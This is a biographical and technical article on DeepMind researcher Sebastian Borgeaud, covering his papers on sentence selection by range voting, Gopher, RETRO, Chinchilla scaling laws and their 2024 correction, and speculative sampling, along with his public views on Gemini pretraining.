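# Sebastian Borgeaud: career, research and public views

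## Cambridge, reinforcement learning and the move to language models

Sebastian Borgeaud is a research engineer at Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini family of language models. Language models assign probabilities to sequences of text and can use them to generate text. *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead*, a December 2025 interview on the MAD Podcast, describes him as "a pre-training lead for Gemini 3". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. In April 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Borgeaud was leading a new team to improve Gemini's coding. The report cited three unnamed sources, according to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*.

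Borgeaud co-wrote three DeepMind papers, on the models Gopher, RETRO and Chinchilla, which deal with how large a language model should be, how much text it should learn from, and whether it can look facts up instead of memorising them. He later helped to lead pretraining on a commercial model, where the answers to the same questions determine how a company uses its computing budget. The papers are detailed, but there is little public information about Borgeaud himself, and it comes mostly from one long interview (his first on any podcast, according to its notes) and a few press reports. The notes misspell his surname once as "Bourgeaud", and he is easy to confuse with Sébastien Bubeck, another AI researcher.

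### Education and arrival at DeepMind

Borgeaud appears to have studied at the University of Cambridge after growing up elsewhere in Europe, since The MAD Podcast titles part of its interview with him "From Europe to Cambridge to DeepMind". His subject, degree and years at Cambridge are unconfirmed.

It is also uncertain when Borgeaud joined DeepMind. Reports put it in 2018. His publications are the firmest evidence, but they only set a latest possible date. The earliest papers in his entry in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, are from 2019, and the first, written with DeepMind researchers, appeared in June. Research of that kind takes months, so a start in 2018 is plausible.

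A second clue is *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (Borgeaud and Emerson, 2019), which lists his affiliation as "DeepMind & University of Cambridge". The paper first appeared in August 2019, but the version with this affiliation discusses research from 2020, so the affiliation is firm evidence only for 2020. It could mean that he was still a student, or equally that he had begun the project at Cambridge and finished it as a DeepMind employee.

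### Choosing a sentence by vote

Among his early papers, Borgeaud is first author only on the one with Guy Emerson, a computational linguist at Cambridge. It addresses how a translation or captioning system should choose one sentence to output when its language model spreads probability over an enormous number of them. Systems usually choose the most likely sentence, which is often a poor one. In dialogue, the most likely reply may be "I don't know", even when most of the probability lies on longer, more informative replies. For machine translation, Borgeaud and Emerson cite earlier work finding that the most likely output is often an empty string.

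There are too many possible sentences to check them all, so most systems of the time used beam search. The program builds sentences one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. At each step the program keeps only the k most promising partial sentences, and at the end it returns the most likely one left. Beyond a certain point, increasing k makes the output worse, even though the program searches more widely.

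Borgeaud and Emerson explain this with an idea from voting theory. They treat each sentence as a candidate in an election, with its probability as its share of the vote. A long, informative sentence has many close variants, while a short, bland one has few. The variants divide the probability among themselves, much as two similar candidates can split a majority and let a third win. As a remedy, they propose range voting, in which every voter gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins. Under this system, adding an exact copy of a candidate cannot cause a rival to win.

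In their method the sentences are both voters and candidates. The score of a candidate c is

score(c) = Σ P(v) · sim(v, c),

where the sum runs over all the voters v, P(v) is the probability that the model gives to v, and sim(v, c) measures how similar c is to v. A probable sentence therefore has a heavy vote, and it shares that vote among the sentences that resemble it. The formula generalises an ordinary average. If the candidates were numbers and similarity fell with the square of the distance between them, the winner would be the mean; if it fell in proportion to the distance, the winner would be the median.

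The result then depends on how similarity is measured. One of the simplest measures is the fraction of the voter's distinct pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in the candidate. It is deliberately asymmetric, in that a candidate scores lower for leaving out the voter's word pairs but not for adding others. More informative sentences therefore gather votes from plainer ones.

In the paper's example, a captioning model with k set to 10 produced ten captions for a photograph. The most likely was "a couple of people that are sitting on a bench", with a probability of 0.00230. The third most likely was "a black and white photo of a man sitting on a bench", with a probability of 0.00079. Range voting with word pairs selects the latter, although its probability was about a third as high.

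Each caption counts in full towards its own score, so the favourite starts with 0.00230 and the black-and-white caption with 0.00079. The other captions then add to both scores according to the word pairs they share with each. "A couple of people sitting on a bench" has seven word pairs, six of which occur in the favourite and three in the black-and-white caption, so it adds more to the favourite's score. But three other captions also begin with "a black and white photo", and several more mention a man on a bench. These add much more to the black-and-white caption's score. Over all ten captions, the favourite reaches about 0.00422 and the black-and-white caption about 0.00426, so the black-and-white caption wins by less than one per cent.

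The ten captions together hold only about 0.8 per cent of the model's total probability, so the winner represents the captions beam search found and may not represent the model's full distribution. Borgeaud and Emerson acknowledge that beam search covers little of the distribution, and they describe using it to pick the voters as the "simplest way" to apply the method.

They tested the method on MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, training a captioning model on 82,783 images and evaluating it on another 40,504. They scored the captions with BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words a caption shares with reference captions written by people. The scores below use runs of up to four words, and higher is better.

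| Way of choosing the caption | BLEU, k = 10 | BLEU, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest sentence (beam search) | 27.16 | 26.31 |
| Beam search corrected for length | 25.76 | 24.72 |
| Voting by shared single words | 25.61 | 24.60 |
| Voting by shared word pairs | 27.22 | 27.13 |
| Voting by the network's internal states | 27.96 | 28.23 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, smoothed BLEU | 27.89 | 29.19 |

Ordinary beam search performs worse when k rises from 10 to 100, while voting by word pairs gets only slightly worse. The best of their own measures compares the average internal state of the network as it generates each sentence, and it beats the best beam-search result by a statistically significant margin. Voting by single words did worse than beam search at both values of k, so voting alone does not guarantee better captions.

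An older method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, scored highest. It picks the sentence with the smallest expected error, treating the model's probabilities as if they were the true ones. Borgeaud and Emerson show that this is equivalent to range voting with BLEU as the measure of similarity. Its high score is unsurprising, since it chooses captions by nearly the same measure later used to grade them. They object that its usual justification assumes the model's probabilities match reality, and if they did, the task would already be solved. They also object that BLEU penalises a candidate for containing more than the voter does, which is the opposite of what they wanted.

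Their case is stronger on variety. With k at 100, beam search produced only 4,150 different captions for the 40,504 images, while voting by word pairs produced 9,221. The word-based measures also gave longer captions, but the internal-state measure, which had their best BLEU score, made them slightly shorter. In machine translation, their simple measures beat the BLEU-based ones even on BLEU, and human judges rated the output of their method higher in both tasks.

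### Games and reinforcement learning

Borgeaud's other early papers are in a different field, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, receiving rewards for good outcomes. DeepMind was then best known for this approach. dblp lists three of these papers, from 2019 and 2020. He is not the first author of any of them, and the author lists alone do not show which parts were his.

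*Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control* (2019), by Tejas Kulkarni and colleagues, describes a system that learns to find objects in video without human labels. The system must reconstruct one frame of a video from another. It can only do this by moving visual features between a small number of points, so it learns to place those points on whatever moves. In Atari games, a learning program that received the points as input needed much less practice than one that worked from raw pixels. Borgeaud is the fourth of seven authors.

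Borgeaud is one of 27 co-authors on *OpenSpiel* (2019), which Marc Lanctot led. OpenSpiel is a free software library of games and learning algorithms, built to let researchers compare methods on the same games. It includes games of chance and skill, with open or hidden information, both competitive and cooperative.

The last of the three, *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020), by Edward Lockhart and colleagues, deals with the stage of bridge before the cards are played, when two partners describe their hands to each other through a restricted code of bids. A program that learns only by playing with copies of itself may invent a code that no human partner understands. The researchers therefore started from the bids of an existing, hand-written program whose conventions people could follow. Their system first imitated those bids and then improved on them through search and further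 training. It set a new best result when partnered with a copy of itself, with the older program and with a human.

Borgeaud then left this line of research. A chapter of the MAD Podcast about the change is titled "Why he left RL [reinforcement learning] for real-world data". The title fits the papers, since a computer can exactly simulate Atari, the OpenSpiel games and bridge, whereas a language model learns from what people have written. He was also partly returning to an earlier subject, as his paper with Emerson had been about language models. The change came around 2020 or 2021. The bridge paper appeared in November 2020, and the first large language model with his name on it appeared in December 2021.

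### Gopher

That model was Gopher, described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The report has 80 authors, and dblp lists Borgeaud second, after Jack Rae. It is a study of model size, measured by the number of parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues trained six models, ranging from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known large model of the time, had 175 billion.

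All six models learned to predict the next token in a stretch of text, with training adjusting their parameters to make the correct token more likely. Each model processed 300 billion tokens from web pages, books, news articles, computer code and Wikipedia. Because they all used the same text, researchers could attribute differences between them to size rather than training data.

The team then tested the models on 152 tasks, including reading comprehension, fact-checking, school and professional examinations, common-sense questions, logic and mathematics. Gopher beat the best earlier language model on 100 of the 124 tasks for which there were published results to compare. On a multiple-choice examination covering 57 subjects, from law to medicine, it answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-3 and an estimated 90 per cent for human experts.

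Increasing model size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language. Gopher also did far better than smaller models in the same family on examinations that reward broad knowledge. In logic, mathematics and common sense, it was often little better than a model with a fortieth of its parameters. The report concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. That judgement concerned the models of 2021, which learned only by predicting text. Language models have since become very strong at mathematics, partly through training methods that were not used for Gopher.

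The larger models were better at detecting toxic language, but they were also more likely to respond to a toxic prompt with toxic text.

The six models differed in size but were all trained on 300 billion tokens, so comparing them could not show whether that was the right amount of text. Gopher was trained on barely more than one token per parameter, which the Chinchilla paper soon found to be far too little.

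## RETRO, Chinchilla and the colleagues behind them

In December 2021, the month of the Gopher report, DeepMind also published *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), with Borgeaud as first author. The paper introduced RETRO, short for Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, a way to improve a language model without making it much larger. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models.

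Larger models do better partly because they perform more computation for each token and partly because their parameters can memorise more text. RETRO separates these benefits by keeping the model fairly small and having it retrieve passages from an external text database. This database held 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion in the tests, whereas earlier retrieval systems for language models had searched at most a few billion.

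### How RETRO works

The researchers first cut the database into chunks of 64 tokens. They used BERT, an older Google language model, to convert each chunk into a list of numbers. Chunks with similar content get similar numbers. The database stores these numbers alongside the chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. The continuation is useful because what followed a similar passage is a clue to what comes next in the new one.

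RETRO then processes a text of up to 2,048 tokens in four steps:

1. The program cuts the text into chunks of 64 tokens and computes BERT's numbers for each chunk.
2. For each chunk, a search program finds the stored chunks with the closest numbers, its "nearest neighbours". The researchers used two neighbours per chunk in training and up to 40 in tests.
3. A small additional network, the encoder, processes the neighbours and their continuations together with the chunk that prompted the search.
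4. The main network predicts the next chunk, one token at a time. In every third layer, starting from the sixth, it combines its own calculations with the encoder's output, giving most weight to the parts of the neighbours that are most relevant to the current token. This operation is called cross-attention.

The neighbours of a chunk help to predict only the text after it. If the program searched with the chunk it was trying to predict, the results could reveal the answer. For the same reason, the researchers excluded neighbours that came from the document the model was training on. RETRO predicts the first chunk of a text without retrieved passages, since there is no earlier chunk to search with.

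BERT stays fixed during training, so the team could find the neighbours for all the training text in advance. Updating BERT would have meant recomputing its embeddings for the whole database. When RETRO generates text, it searches about two trillion tokens in 10 milliseconds, and does so only once every 64 tokens.

One example in the paper starts from a prompt about beavers. Without retrieval, RETRO's text soon moved on to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos. The text stayed on beavers when retrieval was on and the model found passages about dams and lodges.

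### A small model against much larger ones

The largest RETRO model had 7.5 billion parameters. On the Pile, a collection of texts for testing how well models predict different kinds of writing, it performed about as well as GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, which each had roughly 25 times as many parameters. It also beat Gopher on most of the Pile's test sets. Retrieval did not help with mathematics problems or chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, perhaps because the database held few useful passages to retrieve for them.

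The figure of 25 covers only parameters. RETRO also needs its database, whose index takes up 93 terabytes for the full collection. Better text prediction doesn't guarantee better answers. After further training on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, RETRO answered 45.5 per cent correctly, compared with 30.4 per cent for a similar model without retrieval and 54.7 per cent for the best specialised question-answering system in the comparison.

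A more serious concern is that RETRO could score well by copying test text from its database, since both often come from the web. The team removed training documents that closely resembled test documents, but this filter missed partial overlaps, so they also measured the overlap that remained. For each test chunk, they found the ten nearest passages in the training data and the longest run of tokens that any of them shared with the chunk. They then recalculated the scores without the chunks that had more than a given amount of overlap.

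RETRO's advantage was larger where the overlap was greater, so copying accounts for some of it. But RETRO still beat the ordinary model on chunks that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with their neighbours. This check would miss a close paraphrase. A stronger test used Wikipedia articles that people added or heavily edited in September 2021, after the team had collected its data. RETRO outperformed the ordinary model on these articles at every size tested.

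The gain on Wikitext103, a test made from Wikipedia articles, is less trustworthy. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token, and lower is better. RETRO's perplexity was 3.92 with the full database, against 22.96 for the ordinary model. When RETRO retrieved only from Wikipedia, with the test articles removed, its perplexity was 18.97. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of the larger improvement to overlap between the full database and the test articles.

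Retrieval also lets a company update the database, or delete private or offensive text from it, without retraining the model. But a model with direct access to its training text can more easily repeat private information from it. The team also added retrieval to already trained models by training less than a tenth of the parameters on 3 per cent of the usual amount of text. These models performed nearly as well as RETRO models trained from scratch.

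### Chinchilla: dividing a computing budget

RETRO had effectively increased the text available to a model about tenfold. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) took this as a sign that the amount of data mattered more than people had thought. A laboratory usually knows in advance how many chips it can use and for how long, which fixes its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations available for training. It can use that compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, examines which balance between the two gives the best model.

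Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave the standard answer in a 2020 study. They recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built ever larger models and kept training them on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They compared the models by loss, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the actual text. The lower the loss, the more probability the model gave to the tokens that really came next. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

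- **Training curves.** They trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time each. For every level of compute, they then picked out the model with the lowest loss.
- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine levels of compute and trained models of many sizes at each. Very small and very large models both did badly, so the losses formed a valley. A parabola fitted to the valley gave the best size.
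- **A fitted formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs, to predict the loss for any combination of size and data.

All three methods indicated that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should roughly triple.

Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning rate, which sets how much training changes the parameters at each step. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and measured the loss for shorter training partway through long runs, when the learning rate was still high. This made shorter training look less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also used larger models, most with more than 500 million parameters.

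### The formula and a worked example

The fitted formula is a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since no model can predict text with certainty. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The first shrinks as N grows and the second shrinks as D grows, both with diminishing returns.

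Training compute C is approximately 6ND. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If C is fixed, doubling N means halving D. The loss is lowest when a small increase in size would reduce the size term by exactly as much as the matching cut in data would raise the data term, which happens when

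αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that these values are inaccurate. The example below uses their corrected values: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
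| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Approximate compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

By more exact counts, Gopher used 5.8 to 6.3 × 10²³ operations, about the same as Chinchilla. Gopher's limited data added more than twice as much to its loss as its limited size did. In Chinchilla the two contributions are almost equal. By the training-curve estimate, a model of Gopher's size would have needed 5.9 trillion tokens, and about 17 times Gopher's compute, to be compute-optimal.

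### Chinchilla's results in 2022

The team trained Chinchilla to test this prediction. The three methods had given a best size of between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, and the team chose 70 billion. The predicted improvement in loss was small, but the difference on tests was large. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on the 57-subject examination, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another broad collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4 per cent.

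Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took much less compute to run. Without prompting, both models produced text with low and nearly identical average toxicity scores.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and a different mix of the same data sources. In small-scale tests, the changes to the training algorithm and its numerical precision improved results by themselves, so some of Chinchilla's lead may have come from them. The team also compared only two large models, each trained once. The evidence that Gopher was too large for the computing power used to train it is still strong, because the team had predicted this from the 400 smaller runs before training Chinchilla.

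### The 2024 replication and Borgeaud's reply

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the paper. They worked out each model's loss from the colour of its dot, then refitted the formula.

They found that the published formula fit the recovered data poorly and that its margins of error were implausibly narrow. Justifying those margins would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and the Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500. The formula also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20, which matched the other two methods.

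Rounding caused part of the problem. The paper gave β as 0.28, but comments in the document's source file contained a more precise value, 0.2849. Because D is so large, this small difference changes the data term by about 13 per cent. The rest came from a mistake in the fitting, which Borgeaud confirmed in a Twitter thread in 2024. The team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop before it had found the best values. The same mistake had produced the narrow margins.

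The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods, so the replication supports the paper's main advice but contradicts its published constants. Besiroglu and colleagues list several later studies that relied on those constants, including some of Epoch AI's own.

The figure of 20 is still approximate. For models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the parabolas used in the fixed-budget method.

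### Why developers now use more data

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of *training* compute. It leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which grows with the number of parameters and with every use. A company that expects many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter for this reason.

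Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or about 104 per parameter, to reach the same predicted loss. Training it would take about 30 per cent more compute, but processing each token in use would take half as much. The smaller model would use less compute in total once users had put more than about 2.5 trillion tokens through it.

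In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added this running cost to the scaling law and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. Their early calculations used the faulty 2022 constants, but they also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They warn that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra text at such high ratios, so the example above may be somewhat optimistic.

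### Speculative sampling

Borgeaud also worked on making a trained model generate text faster. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues paired Chinchilla with a small "draft" model of 4 billion parameters. A large model normally generates one token at a time, and much of that time is spent moving its parameters through the chips' memory. Checking several proposed tokens together takes about as long as generating one. The draft model therefore proposes a few tokens, four in the main tests, and Chinchilla computes its own probabilities for all of them at once. If the draft model gave a token probability p and Chinchilla gives it q, the program accepts the token whenever q is at least p, and otherwise with probability q/p. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to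 which Chinchilla gives more probability than the draft model did. The output then follows the same probabilities as Chinchilla's own, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. For example, if the draft model chooses "cat" 80 per cent of the time and "dog" 20 per cent, while Chinchilla's probabilities are 60 and 40, the program accepts three quarters of the "cat" tokens, which leaves 60 per cent, and replaces the rest with "dog", which brings "dog" to 40. Generation was about 1.9 to 2 times as fast for summaries and almost 2.5 times as fast for computer code, which is often easier to predict. Leviathan and colleagues independently developed the same basic idea at about the same time.

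### Rae, Hoffmann, Mensch and Sifre

Jack Rae, Jordan Hoffmann, Arthur Mensch and Laurent Sifre worked with Borgeaud on both RETRO and Chinchilla. The conference slides *RETRO*, by Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, list Borgeaud, Mensch, Hoffmann and Sifre as equal contributors, and Rae, Sifre and Erich Elsen as equal senior authors. The Chinchilla paper also marks Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and Sifre as equal contributors, and lists Rae as a co-author without that mark.

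Rae's largest role was on Gopher, as first author. The contributions section of *Scaling Language Models* lists Rae, Borgeaud, Hoffmann and three others under the design of the model and its training. The notes for RETRO and Chinchilla do not list who had the original ideas, wrote the code or ran the experiments, so Borgeaud's place as first author on RETRO and second author on Chinchilla is weak evidence of how much he did compared with the other equal contributors.

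Rae left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2022, but by spring 2025 he was back at Google DeepMind, working on Gemini. The Cognitive Revolution podcast introduced him in an interview, *Scaling "Thinking"*, as a principal research scientist and technical lead for "thinking", the work on getting Gemini to reason at length before answering. Rae recalled that pretraining very large models had been at an "alchemy stage" about six years earlier, with countless things that could go wrong. He moved to Meta later in 2025.

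The others had already left. Mensch co-founded the French AI company Mistral AI in 2023 and became its chief executive. In 2024, Sifre co-founded H Company, a Paris start-up that develops AI agents, and Hoffmann went to Microsoft to lead an AI office in London. Whether all four still hold these positions in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

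## His work and public statements as a pretraining lead for Gemini

Borgeaud stayed at DeepMind when Mensch, Hoffmann and Sifre left, and moved from experimental models to Gemini, which Google launched in December 2023. His individual work is harder to follow from then on because companies publish much less about how they build commercial models.

Borgeaud appears to have been joint lead for text, with Rohan Anil, on the first Gemini models. His roles on Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 are unconfirmed. *Gemini* (Hua, Cideron and colleagues, 2023) and *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) name most contributors without giving their tasks.

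His title on Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, is better documented. The notes to his interview with The MAD Podcast call him "a pre-training lead". TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, an online summary of the interview, says he "leads pre-training on Gemini 3", which makes it sound like one person's job. The podcast's wording is probably more accurate. CSDN's *40天不睡、5人死磕，DeepMind主管爆Gemini大战DeepSeek惨烈内幕*, a June 2026 article from a Chinese site for programmers, gives much the same title to Vlad Feinberg. Borgeaud had reportedly moved to coding by then, so the two men may not have held the title at the same time.

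The podcast released its interview with Borgeaud on 18 December 2025, a month after Gemini 3.

### What the job involves

Borgeaud estimated that 150 to 200 people worked on Gemini's pretraining day to day, divided between data, model, infrastructure and evaluation. Broadly, data staff choose and clean what the model learns from, model researchers design the network, infrastructure engineers keep a very large number of chips working together, and evaluation researchers measure whether a change has helped. TeamDay quotes him as saying that coordinating all this is "actually quite complicated", and that "We're not really building a model anymore" but a whole system around it.

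Borgeaud attributed Gemini 3's improvement to many small gains by a large team, with no single breakthrough. If twenty changes each cut the compute needed for a given result by 2 per cent, and their effects combine fully, the total saving is about a third. But the gains only combine if the changes work together, and a change that helps one researcher's experiment may interfere with everyone else's.

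What Borgeaud calls research taste reflects the limits of a pretraining team, which he said has "a certain budget of complexity" and can take on only so much research risk before things go wrong. The team will therefore often give up some performance for a simpler version of an idea. For example, one version of a method might lower the model's error slightly more than another but require special code in every later experiment, slowing all the work that follows. Borgeaud thought it mattered more for the whole team to keep making progress than for a few people to get ahead.

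The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a team can measure the immediate loss of performance but has to guess how much future work the simpler method will save. Taken too far, the rule would also discourage any large change of architecture, since such changes are nearly always awkward at first. Borgeaud said the team balances fixing current weaknesses against longer-term research, such as work on long inputs.

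According to Feinberg's account in CSDN, when researchers change a network's design, engineers at every level of the software have to make the new version run efficiently. This extra work is one drawback of complexity. Feinberg also said that only five people, split between Silicon Valley and Paris, covered round-the-clock shifts on Gemini 2.0 for 40 days. Chips could fail and data indexes could break at any moment, and an unattended failure could waste millions of dollars of computing time. The five were probably the people looking after the training run, while Borgeaud's figure of 150 to 200 covers everyone whose work goes into such a run and refers to a later model.

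### Scale, architecture and limited data

Borgeaud thinks larger models and more compute still bring improvements, but people have given scale too much credit. In his view, better architecture and data now contribute more.

Borgeaud described pretraining as moving from unlimited to limited data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with ten times the compute needs about three times as much text. That text was easy to find when models used a small fraction of the web, but compute has since grown faster than the supply of useful new text.

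The corrected Chinchilla formula can roughly estimate how this affects scaling. The table shows the extra loss above the formula's minimum for a hypothetical developer who can find only 20 trillion tokens of good text.

| Model and data | Compute | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1× | 0.061 |
| 10 trillion parameters, same text | 10× | 0.043 |
| 100 trillion parameters, same text | 100× | 0.035 |
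| Unlimited parameters, same text | unlimited | 0.028 |
| 10 trillion parameters, 200 trillion tokens | 100× | 0.027 |

Making the model bigger keeps helping, but by less each time. A developer with a hundred times the compute and ten times the text would do slightly better than an infinitely large model trained on the original 20 trillion tokens. The exact figures are unreliable, because the formula comes from models with at most 16 billion parameters and this calculation goes far beyond that size. The formula also assumes that the model is trained on each token only once, whereas developers can repeat their best text. Still, the calculation shows how Borgeaud can believe both that scaling works and that scale isn't enough. A method that gets twice as much out of each token would have the same effect as doubling the text.

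Gemini 3 is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. A small routing component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Adding parameters to an ordinary network increases the computation needed for every token, but a mixture of experts can have a very large number of parameters while keeping the computation per token down. RETRO had pursued a similar aim by moving some of the model's knowledge into a database.

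Gemini 3 also processes text, images and other kinds of data in one network. This makes training more expensive and research more complicated, since a change that improves performance on one kind of data can harm performance on another. Borgeaud judged that the benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

Later evidence from a competitor supports his view of scale. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan had led the 2020 scaling study whose advice the Chinchilla paper overturned. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, or less than about 170 times Chinchilla's total. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*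 (December 2025), that the compute needed for a given result falls about sixfold each year.

This is good evidence that progress doesn't come mostly from larger training runs. It is weaker evidence for Borgeaud's claim, which was specifically about pretraining, because algorithmic progress can also include better post-training. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is compatible with this evidence, since researchers use a great deal of compute to find out which ideas work, even if the final training run is modest.

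### Synthetic data and evaluation

Borgeaud regards synthetic data, which is text written by models to make up for a shortage of other text, as useful but easy to misuse. A model trained on another model's output can pick up its mistakes, and the text may be less varied than what people write. Some model-written text gets into training data by accident, because text from weaker models is already all over the web and developers have to filter it out.

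His answer is to run small controlled tests first. Researchers can train two small models in the same way, except that one gets some synthetic data, and compare the results. If the synthetic data does harm, they find out using little compute. However, such a test covers only one round, so it would not reveal a problem that builds up slowly as each generation of models learns from the output of the one before.

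Borgeaud would not go into how Gemini's training uses reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers.

Small tests also depend on good evaluation, which he considers one of the hardest parts of the work. A pretraining team can't try every idea on a full-sized model, so its measurements on small models have to predict results on large ones. The 2020 scaling study's measurements of unfinished runs, for example, misled developers into building models that were too large for their data.

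The second difficulty is that people don't use the pretrained model directly. Post-training first turns it into an assistant or agent, and an improvement seen after pretraining may have disappeared by then. For example, a change might make the model better at a style of question that post-training would have taught it anyway. According to Feinberg, pretraining and post-training are fairly separate teams at Google DeepMind, so the people who make a change in pretraining may not see its final effect.

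Public benchmarks also become less reliable as their questions spread across the web and end up in training data, much as some test texts had ended up in RETRO's database. A model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. DeepMind now relies on private tests that it builds itself. This protects the questions but prevents outsiders from checking the results or seeing how well the tests predict anything.

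Borgeaud also mentioned, as an informal measure, how much time DeepMind's own researchers spend using the model in their work. He said that this time was increasing and that each generation could clearly do new things. Greater use is only modest evidence of a better model. Researchers quickly notice when a tool is useless, but they also have reasons to use their employer's model even if it isn't the best one.

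### Retrieval and continual learning

A pretrained model contains no information about events after its training data ends. Today's assistants usually address this with a search tool, which finds recent pages and adds them to the model's input. The model's parameters stay the same, so the assistant has to search again the next time someone asks.

Borgeaud, the first author of the RETRO paper, would like retrieval to become part of training, as it was in RETRO. A model that trains with retrieved passages from the start can learn when to rely on them and how to combine them with the information stored in its weights. With a search tool, developers add that skill later. The paper's experiments support training with retrieval in small models. But for a model of Gemini's size, keeping a database available throughout training would add the kind of complexity that Borgeaud tells researchers to be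 careful about.

Another option is to let the model process far more text at once. In standard attention, a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Borgeaud named long inputs and better forms of attention among the subjects for longer-term research. Both matter especially for agents, which build up a long record of actions and results as they work.

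He also hopes that training will change so that a model can keep learning after its release, which researchers call continual learning. This is difficult because the same parameters hold old and new knowledge, so training on this month's news can damage what the model learned before. It would also complicate testing, since the model would keep changing after a company had evaluated it. Borgeaud presented continual learning as a research direction and did not announce a method.

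### Alignment

About a minute of the interview, starting at 42:28, covers how much alignment work belongs in pretraining and how much in post-training. Alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as people intend.

Borgeaud argued against relying on the removal of everything harmful from pretraining data. A model needs some exposure to harmful material, he said, to recognise it and avoid producing it. If a model had never read any racist abuse, for example, it might repeat a slur without recognising it as one, or fail to understand a user who was reporting abuse. On this view, pretraining teaches the model what is harmful, and later training can teach it how to respond.

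The Gopher results fit both sides of this argument, since the larger models were better at recognising toxic language but also more likely to imitate it. Gopher had no later training to discourage this.

His argument is also stronger for insults than for weapons instructions. A model has to learn what insults look like to recognise them, but it can learn that nerve agents are deadly, and refuse to help make them, without being trained on instructions for their production. Developers could therefore accept Borgeaud's point and still remove detailed technical information about weapons.

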